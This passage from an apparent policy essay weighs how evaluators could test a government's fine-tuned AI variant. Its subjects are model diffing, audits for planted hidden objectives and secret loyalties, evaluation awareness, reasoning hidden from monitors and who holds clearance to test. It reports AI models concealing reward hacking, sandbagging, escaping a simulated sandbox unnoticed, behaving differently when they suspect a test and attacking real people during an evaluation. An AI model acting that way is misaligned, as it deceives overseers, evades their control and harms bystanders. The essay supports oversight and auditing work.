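Work by Julian Minder and colleagues in 2025 suggests that narrow fine-tuning can be easy to detect. In the models they studied, the difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned versions carried traces of the training subject even on unrelated text. Amplifying that difference made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data. The traces were much weaker when the training data also included ordinary text, which a careful developer would probably include anyway.

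If diffing showed that a pattern associated with deception had grown stronger in the ministry's variant, evaluators would know to spend more time testing its honesty, but finding no such pattern would not rule out deception.

### Searching for a hidden objective

A variant could follow its rules on every test and still have an aim that nobody wrote down. To study whether auditors would notice such an aim, researchers plant an objective in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is.

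In an experiment published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in training, for instance by putting chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find this objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. This is consistent with the case for deeper access, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate for each level of access.

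AuditBench, a 2026 collection of 56 models with planted behaviors, includes some with secret geopolitical loyalties. An automated auditor did best on these models with tools that generated varied prompts, although tools for reading the models' internals sometimes helped. How easily the auditor found a behavior also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it.

Deliberate underperformance may be harder to catch. In an auditing game published by UK AISI in December 2025, auditors tried ten detection methods but could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the honest ones.

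For a government variant, the most worrying hidden objective might be loyalty to one official, a faction or the developer. An evaluator could look for it by changing only the names in a request. For example, the model should search equally hard for legal objections to an order whether it came from the minister or from a rival. This test would miss a loyalty triggered only by a secret phrase, so evaluators would also want to know who supplied the training data and who approved each training run. We know of no published audit of a government variant for hidden loyalties.

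### Models that recognize tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test much as it does in use, which has become harder to defend. In 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

A model can consider the possibility and still behave the same way, so the 96% does not show that its test results are wrong. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a more telling figure from Anthropic's system card. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a particular choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

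A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how telling models that they are being tested could distort a comparison between versions. Two models attempted a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time and Fable 5.2 34%. When the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rates were 53% and 7%. That line doubled Fable 5.2's advantage from 23 to 46 percentage points. The author calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one task.

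A model's behavior in a test may depend more on what it takes the test's purpose to be than on whether it recognizes the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose moved its score substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved the score substantially in the other. The line in peralice's experiment may have worked because it hinted at the test's purpose.

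If the parent and the variant misinterpret tests in the same way, comparing their scores would cancel out much of the error, but fine-tuning could make them interpret tests differently. A variant trained on thousands of military documents might recognize a standard safety prompt as a test because it seems out of place, or mistake it for a test of helpfulness. The variant's score could then differ from its parent's even if the two would behave identically in actual use.

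Evaluators can reduce the problem by using the ministry's real prompts and by running each test with and without a sentence that identifies it as a test. If the gap between parent and variant differs a lot between the two versions, they should not rely on either figure. They can also check test results against records of real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, but on a closed network only the ministry could do the monitoring after delivery.

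Reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test is becoming less dependable as well. UK AISI estimates that GPT-6 Astra can, without writing down any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts.

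Watching only a model's actions has limits too. In UK AISI's most weakly protected simulated sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who ran these tests, write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. They still consider monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

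Bad behavior in a test remains good evidence even when the model suspects it is being tested. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, if asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They advise evaluators to count such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model appears to think the setting is fake. So if the ministry's variant fails a test, its developer should not be able to dismiss the result on the grounds that the model had recognized the test.

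### Who could test a classified variant

Someone with a security clearance has to do at least part of the testing. The obvious candidates are the customer's evaluators, such as those who test each new Claude model for the Pentagon. They are independent of the developer and know how the military would use the model. But they work for the organization that wanted fewer refusals, so they may be quicker to report a refused order than an answer the rules don't allow.

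The American government has cast doubt on how well it can test AI models. At a hearing on July 30, 2026, Justice Department lawyers argued that the models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Emil Michael had earlier warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record contains no discussion of the Pentagon's ability to test each model, or of why those tests would fail to find such biases.

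The lawyers had a point, since an engineer can trace a circuit but not a model's weights, and planted triggers are hard to find by prompting alone. But their argument is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's practice of approving models for operational use after testing them. Behavioral tests can support only some claims about a model, and the government needed to explain which claims it thought such tests could not support.

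A tester from another part of the same government could be more independent. UK AISI, for example, belongs to Britain's science department, not its defense ministry, and has already tested leading models with their safeguards turned off. If the fictional ministry were British, such a body would have much of the necessary skill, but some of its staff would need clearances and it would still answer to the same cabinet.

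A private laboratory could be independent of both the ministry and the developer, provided that neither could cancel its contract over an unwelcome result. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes a possible arrangement in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Cleared evaluators could work inside a ministry in the same way, and would have the activity records that outsiders normally lack. But few people are likely to have both a high clearance and experience auditing frontier models.

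The developer's cleared staff are the most capable testers because they know the parent model best and have its training data, but they are also the least independent. Their results are useful if someone else chooses some of the prompts and can repeat the tests.

Much of the testing needs no security clearance. Before delivery, outside evaluators could work on the developer's premises to test the ministry's variant for fraud, honesty and acceptance of human oversight. They could use unclassified prompts that copy the ministry's document formats and statements of authority. Cleared testers could then concentrate on real military prompts, the classified search engine and the finished system on the ministry's network. They should also repeat a sample of the earlier tests on that network, with the ministry's instructions and tools in place.
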